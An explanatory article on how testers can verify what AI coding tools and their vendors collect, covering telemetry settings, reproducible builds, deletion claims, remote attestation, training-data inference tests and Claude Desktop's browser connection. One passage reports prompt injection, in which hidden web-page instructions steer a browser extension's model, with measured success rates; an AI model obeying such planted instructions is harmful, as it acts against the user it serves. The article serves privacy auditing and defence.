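A remote setting called tengu_log_datadog_events decides whether Claude Code sends events to Datadog. Hunterbrook collected public bug reports that help date its use. On 6 January 2026, a user complained that Claude Code was contacting datadoghq.com every few seconds. On 13 March, another reported 1.2 million lines of errors in about 80 minutes as the client repeatedly failed to deliver telemetry. Those lines record failed attempts, so they don't show that a large amount of data left the computer.

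On 18 March, Datadog's address and api.anthropic.com failed together, which Hunterbrook also treats as a sign that Datadog had become essential to the product. This is weak evidence, because a fault in the user's own connection would also make both unreachable. Hunterbrook's affiliated investment firm had bet on Datadog's shares rising, so it stood to gain if readers thought the contract was large. The bug reports are public, though, so readers can check them.

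If Anthropic had turned the setting off by May, that might explain why its documentation from that month doesn't mention Datadog. Only a dated record of the setting's value could confirm that it was off by then.

Findings about a chatbot on a website can expire even faster, because the browser may download new code at every visit. When Hunterbrook inspected Claude.ai, the page was set to send performance data to Datadog from 100% of sessions. If Anthropic lowered that figure to 10%, a tester who recorded one session would probably see none. The tester should save the page's JavaScript along with the traffic.

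### What to save and when to test again

Besides the usual details of each run, the tester should save the server's settings response. Without it, nobody can later tell whether a different result came from a change in the server's settings or a change in the program. If the client keeps a copy of the settings on disk, that is worth saving too.

When two results differ, the tester can look for the cause by changing one condition at a time:

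| What differs between the runs | Likely cause if the difference repeats |
|---|---|
| Only the date | A change on the vendor's server |
| Only the program's version, on the same day | An update |
| Only the account, on the same day | Settings that vary by account |

Comparing a program's old and new versions requires a copy of the old one, so testers should keep the installers. Some vendors eventually stop old versions from connecting, which makes the comparison impossible.

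A tester can also use a saved response to check whether a later version can still upload a repository. For example, a tester who still has the settings that Grok Build received in early July can run a later version on a dummy project and set the proxy to replace the server's new response with the old one. If the client tries to upload the repository, the upload code still works and the vendor could reactivate it. That doesn't mean the vendor is using it, and the write-up has to mention that the tester altered the response.

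A simple schedule could look like this:

| When | What to run |
|---|---|
| After each update | One run in which the model reads nothing and one normal task, with new markers |
| Every month, even without an update | The same two runs, on at least two accounts |
| Every six months | The full test, with opt-outs, a long task, and both small and large projects |

Some events justify a new test straight away:

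- The settings response changes.
- The vendor revises its terms or its data-usage page.
- The vendor adds or renames a privacy setting.
- A new feature needs access to whole projects, such as indexing, a wiki or synchronisation.
- The user moves to another type of account.
- The product changes its name or owner.
- Someone publishes a finding about the tool, or the vendor announces a fix.

Releasebot's *ZCode Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists six ZCode releases between 23 October and 1 December, about one every eight days. Few people will keep testing each update by hand at that rate, so it helps to put the short test in a script.

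### What published source lets people check

SpaceXAI published Grok Build's source code on 15 July. According to the company's *Grok Build is Now Open Source* (2026), the published source includes the code that assembles the model's context, runs tools, draws the terminal interface and loads extensions. Readers can now look up which files the client puts in a model request, which settings it accepts and what their defaults are.

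Willison counted 844,530 lines of code and found remnants of the old upload system. One function, upload_session_state, now returned a fixed error. This is a stronger safeguard than a remote setting because changing a value on the server can't make the function upload anything. However, its name suggests it handled session archives, so someone would have to trace the repository uploads separately. Willison wrote only that the upload code seemed to have been disabled.

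The release contained a single commit. ZCode's source, which Z.ai published on 21 September, had two, according to Stan. With so little history, neither repository shows when programmers added the uploads or what they wrote about the purpose at the time. Old installers are more helpful for dating a feature, because a tester can search each version for it.

OpenAI already develops Codex in a public repository, so anyone can search the history to find when Codex began sending separate usage metrics. The Pragmatic Engineer argues that a secret upload function in Codex would be visible in its source. That is true only if the function is in the published code and OpenAI built the installed program from that code. Even then, someone would have to find the function in the 950,933 lines that Willison counted.

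### The gap between the source and the installed program

*Grok Build Is Now Open Source* (2026), an article on yage.ai, tested that assumption for Grok Build. The official Mac version of 0.2.102 listed ab5ebf69acec as the commit SpaceXAI had built it from. That commit wasn't in the public repository and didn't match the one in the repository's SOURCE_REV file.

The mismatch is not evidence of tampering. According to the project's README, *Grok Build TUI*, SpaceXAI periodically copies code from a private repository to the public one and records the private commit in SOURCE_REV. It distributes the finished programs separately, so it could easily build one from a commit made between two copies. A reader then couldn't tell which parts of the public code are also in the program.

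The version numbers didn't help at first either. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src 8adf9013a092* (2026), the first public copy was numbered 0.1.220-alpha.4, although users already had 0.2.93. SpaceXAI changed the number to 0.2.101 on 16 July. The old number may have been a label that nobody had updated.

As of 19 July, the yage.ai article found no release tag linking an official Grok Build program to a public commit, and no complete instructions for reproducing an official program. The build tools may also make it harder to match a program to its source. The Pragmatic Engineer quotes engineer Elliot Arledge, who got more than 190 errors when compiling the project's tests with Cargo, Rust's usual build tool. The same code would have worked in Bazel, another build tool. After repairs, 24,663 tests passed and 28 failed. The errors were in the tests, so they didn't prevent people from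 building Grok Build itself. But if SpaceXAI uses Bazel for its releases, someone using Cargo would probably get a different file even from identical source.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a rebuild of Grok Build or ZCode that matches the vendor's program. ferstar's check of ZCode covered the published source, not the contents of the installer. A partial comparison should be feasible for ZCode because it is an Electron application. A tester can build it from source, unpack app.asar from both that build and the vendor's copy, and compare the JavaScript files. Grok Build is compiled Rust, so any differences would be much harder to read.

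Until someone makes such a comparison, an audit of the source and an audit of the program are separate evidence. A user who wants one audit to cover both can compile a public commit, test the resulting program and use it instead of the vendor's copy.

### Reproducible builds, signatures and release logs

A build is reproducible if people who compile the same source with the same tools get exactly the same file. Wasabi's *Deterministic Build*, the instructions for checking a Bitcoin wallet program, follows a procedure that would also suit a coding agent:

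1. Download the exact commit behind the release.
2. Use the same operating system and the compiler version that was current at the time.
3. Build the program.
4. Compare the result with the official download.

If a program built from the published source matches the vendor's release, the published source and tools produce the program that users install. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because identical input can produce different files. In *Is it possible to make reproducible builds?* (2024), a user of NSIS, which makes Windows installers, reports getting a different hash each time from the same input, probably because the installer contained the time of the build. File order and folder names can cause similar differences. On a Mac, the program also includes the vendor's digital signature, which nobody else can recreate, so the tester has to compare the files without it.

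Vendors can offer other kinds of proof too:

| Method | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed release | Someone with the vendor's key approved this file, and nobody has altered it since | Which source the vendor used |
| Build attestation, a signed record of how a system made the file | The build system linked the file to a particular commit | Whether the build system was trustworthy |
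| Reproducible build | The source and tools produce this file | Whether the source and tools are harmless |
| Public release log | The vendor listed this file's hash where everyone can see it | What the file does |

A public release log is a list of hashes of released files, designed so that the vendor can't remove or change an entry unnoticed. If the updater installs only files whose hashes are on the list, the vendor can't give one customer a special version without leaving a public record. This helps testers, who otherwise can't be sure that another user with the same version number has the same program.

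None of these methods prevents remote settings from changing the program's behaviour. Grok Build 0.2.93 had the same hash before and after the uploads stopped, so even a perfect rebuild would not have revealed the change. The source does show which features the server can turn on, and anyone can build a version that ignores the server's settings. A commenter on cereblab's audit, thedavidweng, advertised a community build of Grok Build as sending no secrets to the company. Users have to trust that build unless they compile it themselves.

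### Ken Thompson's compiler

Even a reproducible build depends on the compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained the problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*:

1. Someone changes a compiler so that when it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a secret password.
2. They also make it recognise its own source code and add both changes to any new compiler it builds.
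3. They compile this version, then delete the changes from the source.

The source of the compiler and the login program now looks clean, but the compiled programs still contain the hidden code. Two people who rebuild the login program with this compiler will get identical files, and both files will accept the secret password.

Dong (2020), in *reproducible builds*, discussed a similar objection on a podcast. A host cited an online comment pointing out that building from a ready-made virtual machine means trusting whoever packaged it, and Dong agreed. One response is to rebuild the compiler without relying on an existing compiled copy. jakstys.lt's *zig reproduced without binaries* describes doing this for zig1.wasm, a compiled file that the Zig programming language uses to build its compiler. The old source needed some changes, but the hash of the rebuilt file matched that of the official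 one.

A compiler is unlikely to be the source of a hidden upload in a coding agent. A vendor that wanted to hide an upload could much more easily distribute a program that didn't match its published source, or turn the upload on from its server. Even an upload inserted by a compiler would produce network traffic.

### The promised reviews of ZCode

SpaceXAI's announcement of its source release does not mention an outside review. Z.ai commissioned two outside reviews of ZCode, and Yicai's *智谱完成ZCode开源并整改* (2026) summarises the results as the company gave them. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology found no data in the storage area and confirmed that version 3.14.0 no longer created or uploaded snapshots. NSFOCUS confirmed that Z.ai had deleted the storage area, and found no route in 3.14.0 that could trigger a snapshot or send files out. The finding about sending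 files presumably refers to background uploads, since a cloud coding agent has to send the files the model reads.

Z.ai promised a full assessment report and, according to TMTPost's *智谱回应数据隐私争议* (2026), monthly publication of code security audits. On 24 September, TechNode's *Zhipu says ZCode removed repository-upload paths after data controversy* (2026) reported that the full reports were still unpublished. Later press coverage doesn't seem to mention any, although Z.ai could have published one without attracting attention. Without the full reports, outsiders can't see which tests the reviewers ran or whether they examined the installer that users downloaded.

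The reviews are also becoming outdated, as ZCode had reached version 4.1.2 by 1 December. Releasebot lists several new features that can involve sending data, including website publishing, more detailed crash reports and control of the user's browser. The notes for version 4.0.0 also mention a "configuration service", so the client probably gets some of its settings from a server. A review of the September version can't establish what that service turns on in December.

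## What cannot be seen from the user's computer: storage, training and deletion

Even an up-to-date review of ZCode's client would not show what Z.ai does with the data its servers receive. Two hypothetical vendors, Heron and Ibis, distribute the same client. A user sends the same file to both, and both servers return the same answer with status code 200.

| | Heron | Ibis |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Holds the file in memory until it has answered | Copies the file to disk and keeps it for five years |
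| Training | Never uses the file | Adds the file to its next training set |
| Staff access | Nobody can open the file | Any support engineer can search it |
| Sharing | Sends it to nobody | Forwards it to a contractor |
| Deletion | Has nothing left to delete | Hides the file from the user's account but keeps it |

A tester on the user's computer can observe only what the client does and what the server returns. Both are the same for these vendors, so the tester can't tell them apart with recordings, planted markers or code searches, even by repeating the tests.

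A server's reply can sometimes prove that the vendor stored data. If a user signs in on a new computer and last month's chats appear, the vendor must have kept them. But when a deleted chat disappears from the list, the vendor may have erased the text or only stopped displaying it.

### The deletion promises after Grok Build and ZCode

After the Grok Build audit, Musk promised that all user data uploaded before then would be "completely and utterly deleted". The company's thread, which Willison quotes, doesn't make clear whether the deletion was finished. One sentence refers to "all retained data deleted", while another says "we are deleting" the coding data the company had kept. The quoted statements don't give a completion date, mention backups or name an outside body that checked the deletion. The company may well have deleted everything, but users have only its statements to rely on.

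Deletion also destroys evidence. Someone who ran Grok Build in their home folder might want to know which files SpaceXAI received so they can change the right passwords. Once the company has erased its copy, it may no longer be able to tell them.

Z.ai supported its promise with two outside reviews, which reported the storage area empty and deleted. Both published findings about stored data concern only that area, which Stan calls zcode-prod.

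Z.ai invited the reviewers after it had finished its fixes. They could see that the storage area was empty, but that alone didn't show when the files were deleted or whether anyone had copied them first. Copies could also exist elsewhere, because Z.ai's server could apparently index the snapshots, and an index can be stored apart from the original files. To check Z.ai's claim that it deleted uploads as soon as a wiki page was ready, a reviewer would need logs showing when each file arrived, was opened and was deleted.

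ferstar's second look at the client has a similar limit. According to 虎嗅网's *比Grok Build、Cursor 都狠？* (2026), ferstar found that version 3.14.0 no longer contained the upload code and that the server address which used to grant permission for uploads now returned a "not found" error. That is good evidence that Z.ai had closed this route. It reveals nothing about the files that had already arrived, and the same article notes that Z.ai hadn't disclosed how many repositories it received or how long the feature had been on by default.

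### The letter from Taiyuan Chengming

On 19 September 2026, Taiyuan Chengming Technology, the small software company that had counted six affected workspaces, published a letter to Z.ai with 12 demands. Chengming told 红星资本局 that ZCode had uploaded 34,549 files, about 425 MB (*智谱ZCode“偷传用户代码”风波持续发酵，一企业发函要求作出12项答复*, 2026). The letter claims that these included database passwords, cloud credentials and employees' personal information. Chengming hasn't shown that all the files reached Z.ai, because an archive found on disk doesn't prove that its contents arrived, but it sensibly replaced all its credentials anyway.

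Most of the demands concern things that Chengming couldn't investigate itself. As DoNews summarises them, the company wanted Z.ai to:

- delete the data, along with caches, backups and anything derived from it, and certify that it had done so
- explain exactly what "destroyed" covered in its public statement
- disclose whether it had shared the data, trained on it or moved it abroad
- explain who held the private key, and hand over logs of everyone who had opened, downloaded or exported the data

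The question about moving data abroad arose when Chengming saw ZCode's requests going to a Singapore company, although its contract was with Z.ai's Beijing company. DoNews adds that, according to ZCode's English privacy policy, personal data is generally processed in Singapore. Under Chinese law, a company that exports personal data must pass a government security assessment, obtain a certification or use a standard contract. A traffic recording can't show whether the data went abroad, because a server in either country can pass it to the other.

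Chengming set a deadline of 10 October. By 20 September, Z.ai had contacted Chengming to arrange talks, but Chengming had received no written answer or proof of deletion. When 红星资本局 asked about the letter, someone at Z.ai called the matter "false news", but it is unclear which claims Z.ai was disputing. In its public statement of 21 September, Z.ai answered the questions about deletion and training in general terms but didn't address the private key, the access logs or transfers abroad. These reports all predate the deadline, so they don't show whether Z.ai later replied to Chengming privately.

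A written answer would still have been Z.ai's own account, but it would have been useful because Z.ai would risk more by making a specific false statement to a customer threatening legal action than by making a vague one to the public.

### When a court forbids deletion

A court can require a vendor to keep data that it intended to delete. The New York Times and other publishers, which are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, argued that chats users had deleted might contain evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

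OpenAI normally erases a deleted ChatGPT conversation within 30 days. Under the order, it had to keep deleted conversations, including those from Free, Plus and Pro accounts, in separate storage that it said only a small legal and security team could open. A user who deleted a chat that June would have seen it disappear from the screen as usual. They could have learned about the order from the news, but not by inspecting their computer.

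OpenAI said that the order didn't affect business customers on its Enterprise plan or those who used its API, the interface for programmers, with zero data retention. Zero data retention has a practical advantage, because a court can't suspend the deletion of data that the vendor never stored.

The duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI still had to keep much of the data it had already preserved. In November, Judge Wang also ordered it to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld that decision in January 2026. Users who recorded their ChatGPT traffic could not have learned from it that the publishers' lawyers might later read some of what they sent.

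### Other evidence about a vendor's servers

Users who can't look at the servers have to rely on people who can, or who can make the vendor answer.

| Source | What it examines | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Data access request | Whatever the vendor finds under the person's name or account | Data not linked to the account, and company code that isn't personal data |
| Audit or certificate | The systems and controls that the vendor and auditor agreed to cover | Everything outside that scope, and usually any one user's files |
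| Zero data retention contract | Nothing, since it is a promise | Breaches that nobody notices, and exceptions in the contract |
| Regulator's investigation | Records and explanations that the regulator demands | Practices it doesn't ask about, and servers it can't reach |
| Court disclosure | Records relevant to the dispute | Everything else, and much of the material stays confidential |
| Whistleblower | What an insider saw | What the insider didn't see or misunderstood |

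A data access request is the only one of these that an individual can start for free. Under the European Union's data protection law, a company normally has a month to give people a copy of their personal data and tell them how long it will keep the data. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that people can generally also learn the names of those who receive their data.

A tester can combine such a request with a planted marker. If the vendor's reply contains a marker from a file the client uploaded in the background, the vendor stored that file. If the marker is missing, the vendor may have deleted the file or searched only the main account database. Including the upload time and any identifier from the recording in the request makes it harder for the vendor to overlook the right system.

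In a SOC 2 Type 2 audit, which is common among cloud companies, an accounting firm tests whether the vendor followed its own security controls over several months. For example, the auditor might pick 25 deletion requests and check that staff completed them. This is useful evidence that the deletion process works, but the audit could miss a background upload that nobody listed as part of the system. It helps to check which products and dates the audit report covers.

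Retention contracts have exceptions too. On 20 September, two days after its apology for ZCode, Z.ai announced a mode for its model platform that would stop storing prompts and answers. According to 古月, the mode excludes batch jobs and file management, and Z.ai may still keep data for 30 days or more where the law requires it. The promise would therefore not cover a document that a customer uploads through the file interface.

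Whistleblowers can reveal failures that a vendor's management may not have wanted to measure. Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, alleged in 2022 that the company didn't reliably delete the data of people who had closed their accounts, partly because it had lost track of where the data was. Twitter said his allegations were inaccurate. If he was right, Twitter couldn't have kept a promise to delete everything, even if it had made the promise sincerely.

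### What regulators have found

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission investigated the Chinese chatbot company DeepSeek after its app launched there in January 2025. In April, the commission found that DeepSeek had transferred users' data to companies in China and the United States without their consent. DeepSeek had also sent the text of users' prompts, along with device and network information, to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, an affiliate of ByteDance.

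Part of this was visible from outside. The security firm NowSecure had reported in February that DeepSeek's iPhone application sent data to Volcano Engine. The commission could go further because it could demand an explanation from DeepSeek, which said it used Volcano's services to improve security and the user experience. The commission concluded that sending the prompts wasn't necessary, and DeepSeek stopped sending them on 10 April. The commission also told DeepSeek to have the prompts it had already sent destroyed, but checking a server in Beijing is much harder for a regulator in Seoul than reading a company's answers.

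The US Federal Trade Commission has brought cases against companies it accused of failing to delete user data. In 2021 it alleged that Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, had promised to delete the photos of users who deactivated their accounts but kept them indefinitely. The settlement required the company to delete those photos and the face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2023 the agency alleged that Amazon had for a time kept transcripts of children's Alexa voice recordings after parents asked it to delete the recordings. Amazon paid $25 million to settle and denied breaking the law.

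The Alexa case is a useful model for AI tools. Deleting the original isn't enough if the vendor keeps a transcript, an embedding or a summary, and a user who checks only that the recording is gone won't discover what was kept. Investigations can reveal this, but they take a long time. Everalbum's users had no way of knowing at the time that the company was keeping their photos.

### Remote attestation

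Remote attestation lets a client check which software a server is running before it sends any data. It depends on secure hardware, meaning a chip that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and holds a signing key that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to extract. A typical system works like this:

1. The vendor publishes a hash of its server software in a public release log.
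2. When the server starts, the secure hardware computes a hash of the software it loads. This is called the measurement.
3. The isolated software creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one in protected memory.
4. The client asks the server for proof and includes a new random number, so that the server can't reuse an old reply.
5. The hardware signs a statement containing the measurement, the public key and the random number.
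6. The client checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the measurement is in the public log.
7. If both checks succeed, the client encrypts the request with that public key and sends it.

If the vendor adds a line of code that saves every prompt, the software's hash changes. The client then sends nothing unless the new hash is in the log, where outsiders can see that the vendor has released a different version. In the Heron and Ibis example, the client could then tell the two servers apart.

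Someone still has to read the program that the hash identifies and confirm that it doesn't store or forward prompts. Matching source code to the finished program is as hard for server software as it is for a client.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. The device encrypts each request so that only servers running software listed in Apple's public log can read it. The servers have no remote login for Apple's staff and no general-purpose logging, and Apple designed them to keep nothing from a request after answering it. A relay run by another company hides the user's network address. Apple publishes the server software for inspection, along with the source code of some security components, and has offered up to $1 million for reports of serious flaws.

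An Apple user can also export a report of the requests their device sent to Private Cloud Compute. The report helps a tester compare what happened on the device with what the system was supposed to do, although Apple also wrote the reporting software.

In April 2025, Meta announced a similar system for WhatsApp called Private Processing, which handles optional AI features such as summaries of unread messages. The phone compares the server's measurement with a ledger kept by another company before it opens an encrypted connection. Meta designed the system not to keep messages after processing them.

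Users of both designs still have to trust the company that makes the chip and certifies its keys. For Private Cloud Compute, that company is Apple, which says an outside observer monitors part of its process for certifying new servers. The client also has to perform the checks correctly. It could still send the same data to a second server that has no attestation, though a traffic recording could help to reveal this.

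The hardware is also vulnerable. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on Intel and AMD server chips, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Each uses a small device fitted between the processor and its memory. The Battering RAM device cost about $50, and the equipment for TEE.fail cost less than $1,000. TEE.fail extracted signing keys that could produce false attestations, so a client might accept a server whose operator was reading everything.

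Intel and AMD responded that these protections weren't meant to stop physical attacks. That position is reasonable if the threat is a thief or another cloud customer, but less reassuring if the user is worried about the vendor, because the vendor or its hosting company has physical access to the machines. The three attacks didn't target Apple's chips. Even on the affected chips, attestation makes it much harder to copy data secretly, since a vendor would have to tamper with hardware instead of changing one line of code.

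### Can a model's answers reveal its training data?

Z.ai's denial that it trained on users' code is hard to test, and guesses about motive don't help much. *智谱ZCode传包风波，那些没回答的事* (2026), an analysis republished on Huxiu, argues that project histories would make excellent training material because they contain real changes in the order programmers made them. Snapshots taken around each prompt could also show whether a user kept or undid the agent's edit. But the analysis points out that a company collecting training data wouldn't need hundreds of megabytes of cached large files, and it finds careless engineering a better explanation than a deliberate plan. That seems right for the contents of the archives, but Z.ai could still have used the data later even if it collected it carelessly.

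Researchers have tried to guess whether a particular passage was in a language model's training data by testing the model itself. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and text it was trained on often gets a higher probability than similar text it wasn't trained on. Tests that use this difference are called membership inference tests.

Tests for whether a particular text was in a model's training data are unreliable for large models. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried several on models with up to 12 billion parameters, whose training data was public, in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* In most settings the tests barely beat guessing. A large model sees most passages only once or a few times, so each leaves little trace, and ordinary code is hard to tell apart from similar code the model may have seen.

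Some earlier results had looked much better because the researchers had used old texts as examples of training data and newer ones as examples of unseen data. A test could therefore succeed from the texts' dates alone. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) demonstrated this with simple methods that did not use the model at all and still did better than the published tests.

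A stronger approach is to train many similar models, some with the passage and some without, and compare the suspect model with both groups. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) did this with models of up to a billion parameters. In realistic conditions, their test scored a passage from the training data higher than one from outside it less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An ordinary user also couldn't afford to repeat this for a commercial model.

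Planted markers work better because the tester knows that nobody else wrote them. Suppose a tester generates 1,000 random strings, puts one chosen at random in a private project, and never uses the other 999. A later model that wasn't trained on the planted string would have only a 0.1% chance of assigning it the highest probability of the 1,000. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) recommend this kind of design in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* because it lets the tester calculate how often the test would wrongly indicate that a vendor had trained on the data.

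The method requires access to the model's probabilities, which many chatbots don't provide. The tester can instead give the model the first ten characters of a 20-character marker and ask it to continue. If the marker uses capital letters and digits, the chance of guessing the rest is about one in 3.7 quadrillion.

A correct continuation would be very strong evidence that the model had access to the marker, but it wouldn't prove that the model was trained on it. The product might have stored the old conversation and added it to the new prompt, so the tester should use a new account with memory and web search turned off. The marker must also stay secret until the test is over. cereblab published the prefix of its fake credentials in July 2026, so a later model could have learned that prefix from the audit.

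A failed test is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) planted invented sentences, or "traps", in the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model for *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*. They could not reliably detect short or medium-length traps even after 100 repetitions. With long traps repeated 1,000 times, their test ranked a planted sentence above an unused one about 75% of the time. A marker in one private project might appear only once, and a vendor that removes duplicates or anything resembling a password would probably discard it before training.

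The vendor could also use the project to test how well a new coding agent performs, without training a language model on it. Private code that no model has seen is valuable for such tests, which would leave no trace in the model's answers.

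## Judging a published finding

Most people who read that a coding tool uploads their code will never repeat the test. They have to judge the write-up, often on the day it appears and before anyone else has tried to confirm it. They can check eight things, in this order:

1. Version and hash. The author should name the exact version and ideally give the program file's hash. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the finding applies to their own copy.
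2. Recordings. The author should have kept the captured requests or files, and published enough of them for someone else to examine.
3. Control runs. If the claim is that a tool uploads files, there should be a run in which it had no reason to. If the claim is that it doesn't, there should be a run in which the recording did catch a planted marker.
4. Trigger. "It uploads your code" could mean at every launch, after each prompt, or only when the user clicks a button.
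5. The server's reply. A request that left the computer may still have failed.
6. Stated limits. A careful author lists what the test didn't cover. Corrections also count in the author's favour, as with cereblab's retraction of an early conclusion about Grok Build.
7. Replication. A second person needs their own recording. News articles that retell the first report don't count.
8. The vendor's reply. An admission is strong evidence. A denial is only as good as its wording, and silence proves nothing.

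A report can fail several of these checks and still be right, because different claims need different checks. For example, proving that an application wrote a file to disk doesn't require a server's reply. It helps to identify the report's strongest claim and the check it depends on.

### Claude Desktop's browser connection

In April 2026, Alexander Hanff was debugging his own program when he found an Anthropic file in a folder belonging to the Brave web browser. He had installed Claude Desktop but never an Anthropic browser extension. He described the discovery in That Privacy Guy's *Anthropic silently installed a spyware bridge on my machine*.

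The file sets up native messaging, a standard feature of Chrome and other browsers based on Chromium. Extensions run in a sandbox that stops them from starting other programs, and native messaging is a controlled exception:

1. An application puts a small file, called a manifest, in a folder that the browser checks. The manifest names a helper program and the extensions that may use it.
2. An extension asks the browser to connect it to the helper.
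3. The browser looks for the extension's ID in the manifest.
4. If the ID is there, the browser starts the helper outside the sandbox, with the same permissions as the user.
5. The extension and the helper exchange messages directly on the computer.

Hanff's manifest named a helper inside Claude Desktop and three extension IDs, one of which belongs to Anthropic's published Claude extension.

There is excellent evidence that Claude Desktop wrote the file. On a second Mac, Hanff found identical copies in the folders of seven browsers, and Claude Desktop's log listed each installation. Only Brave and Chrome were on that Mac. Hanff writes that four of the seven browsers were missing, but his listing shows that five were: Edge, Chromium, Arc, Vivaldi and Opera.

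Hanff doesn't give Claude Desktop's version number, although the helper's signature, dated 16 April 2026, narrows it down. Hanff also has no clean installation for comparison. Malwarebytes' *Researcher claims Claude Desktop installs “spyware” on macOS* (2026) mentions a test on a "clean machine", but Hanff mentions only a second machine, where the Chrome manifest dated from December 2025. The log largely makes up for this.

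The evidence is weaker for Hanff's claim that Claude Desktop rewrites the manifests at every launch and that deleting them therefore doesn't help. The logs show 31 completed installations, but he doesn't say how often he had launched the application. A direct test would be to delete one manifest, restart Claude Desktop and see whether the file returns.

None of this shows that data left the computer. Hanff writes that the connection "does nothing" until an extension calls it, and he published no network recording. An intercepting proxy wouldn't capture the messages between the extension and the helper, because they don't cross the network. To find out what the connection adds, a tester could install the Claude extension, give it the same task with and without the manifest, and record traffic from both the browser and Claude Desktop each time.

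Hanff lists what the connection could allow, including reading pages, filling in forms and using sites where the user is signed in. He takes this list from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code's browser feature, which he stresses is a separate product with its own manifest. Claude Desktop's helper may well have the same abilities, but Hanff doesn't demonstrate that it does.

Hanff also overstates one risk. Anthropic had tested its Chrome extension against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the model in a web page. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without protections and 11.2% with them. Hanff uses the figure without protections to say that an attack would work about one time in four. Neither figure applies to someone who hasn't installed the extension.

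### Was it spyware?

Spyware usually means software that secretly gathers information about someone and passes it on. Hanff found a permission that could later help software do this, and he calls it "pre-installed spyware capability". That description would fit almost any program with access to the user's files. Malwarebytes criticised the silent installation but thought the word "spyware" unfair. Noah Kenney, a security researcher at Digital 520, confirmed the behaviour and also disputed the label, according to eWeek's *Claude Desktop’s Silent Browser Link Sparks Privacy Concerns* (2026).

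The complaint about undisclosed access is still fair. Someone who installs a desktop chatbot has no reason to expect it to change another company's browser, or to prepare a connection for a browser they don't have. The manifest also makes some attacks easier, because an attacker who took over one of the three extensions could start the helper outside the sandbox without registering it first.

Anthropic could easily have disclosed the installation. Hanff suggests asking the user at first launch, registering the helper only in the browser where the user installs the extension, and listing every such connection in Claude Desktop's settings. He also argues that the installation broke the EU's ePrivacy Directive, which generally requires consent before a company stores information on someone's device. That is his legal opinion, which the technical evidence can't prove or disprove.

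Malwarebytes found no response from Anthropic on 22 April and asked for one. On 27 April, eWeek still knew of no public comment. In a later notice on the page for *Using Claude to reclaim privacy by replacing mobile apps*, That Privacy Guy complains that Anthropic ignored the findings and announces a formal demand with a 72-hour deadline.

Mac users don't have to rely on any of these accounts. This command lists the manifests, if there are any:

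```
find ~/Library/Application\ Support -name "com.anthropic.claude_browser_extension*"
```

### Windows 11's record of coding agents

Sometimes the operating system collects the data about a coding agent. *Windows 11 Is Collecting Data on Which Coding Agents and Developer Tools* (Li, 16 November 2026) describes a Windows component that records which agents have run. Li had asked an AI to look for undocumented features in Windows, and it found names such as codex.exe, claude.exe and cursor.exe in the file MissionControlAggregator.dll. Li then read the surrounding code in a disassembler and checked that the component was running.

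It works like this:

1. Windows already creates events when programs run, and the component receives them.
2. The component compares each program's file name with its list.
3. If it finds a match, it sets one bit, a yes-or-no mark. There are four bits for terminal agents, five for desktop agents and twelve for categories of developer tools.
4. About once a day, it puts the 21 bits into a report named Segments.SubCohorts and passes this to Windows' diagnostics service.

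Li found no prompts or source code in the report. The component also appears to discard details such as how long each program ran, though Li inferred that from the code.

To test the component, Li copied cmd.exe, the Windows command prompt, to a file named codex.exe and ran it. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Windows 11 meldet Starts von Coding-Agenten*, the component set the Codex bit. The record therefore shows only that a program named codex.exe ran, not that anyone used Codex. Because the renamed file contained none of OpenAI's code, the test also shows that Windows made the record by itself.

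Li wrote that Windows uploads the data to Microsoft unless the user has turned off optional diagnostic data. The published evidence stops one step earlier:

| Step | Evidence | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Windows recorded the run | The Codex bit changed after Li's test | Strong |
| Windows queued a report | Li found it in the upload queue, marked as optional data | Strong for that computer |
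| Windows sent the report | No recording of a connection | Likely but unproven |
| Microsoft's server accepted it | No recorded reply | Unknown |

The upload is likely, since the queue holds data that Windows is set to send. But *Coding agent and developer tool records in Windows 11 diagnostic data* (2026) quotes Microsoft's warning about its tool for viewing this data: "Seeing an event doesn't necessarily mean it has been uploaded yet." According to an older version of Microsoft's support page, the company collects some optional data from only a small sample of devices.

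Li's finding also comes from only one virtual machine, running Windows build 26200.9974, where Microsoft had turned the feature on remotely as an experiment. The feature was off in the standard installation image, so someone with the same build could repeat the test and find nothing without proving Li wrong. As of 17 November, Cornelißen knew of no independent confirmation and no statement from Microsoft.

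### When the operating system is the sender

A tester who recorded only Codex's traffic would miss this report. One who recorded the whole computer's traffic might see a connection to Microsoft shortly after starting Codex and blame OpenAI. As long as the program's name was on the list, the report would still be sent if the tester turned off Codex's own metrics or switched to a model that runs locally.

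The tester can avoid this mistake by checking which process opened the connection. On Li's machine, the component ran inside AggregatorHost.exe, which the Windows diagnostics service had started. A set-up like Pye's records only the coding agent, so it misses anything the operating system sends about the agent.

Microsoft had disclosed the general practice. *Coding agent and developer tool records in Windows 11 diagnostic data* quotes a guide that lists "which programs are launched on a device, how long they run" as part of optional data. That description would cover codex.exe, but few people would guess from it that Windows keeps a separate list of coding agents. Microsoft hasn't explained what it uses the list for. Cornelißen suggests, clearly as a guess, that the company wants to know how many people use Claude Code or Cursor instead of its own GitHub Copilot.

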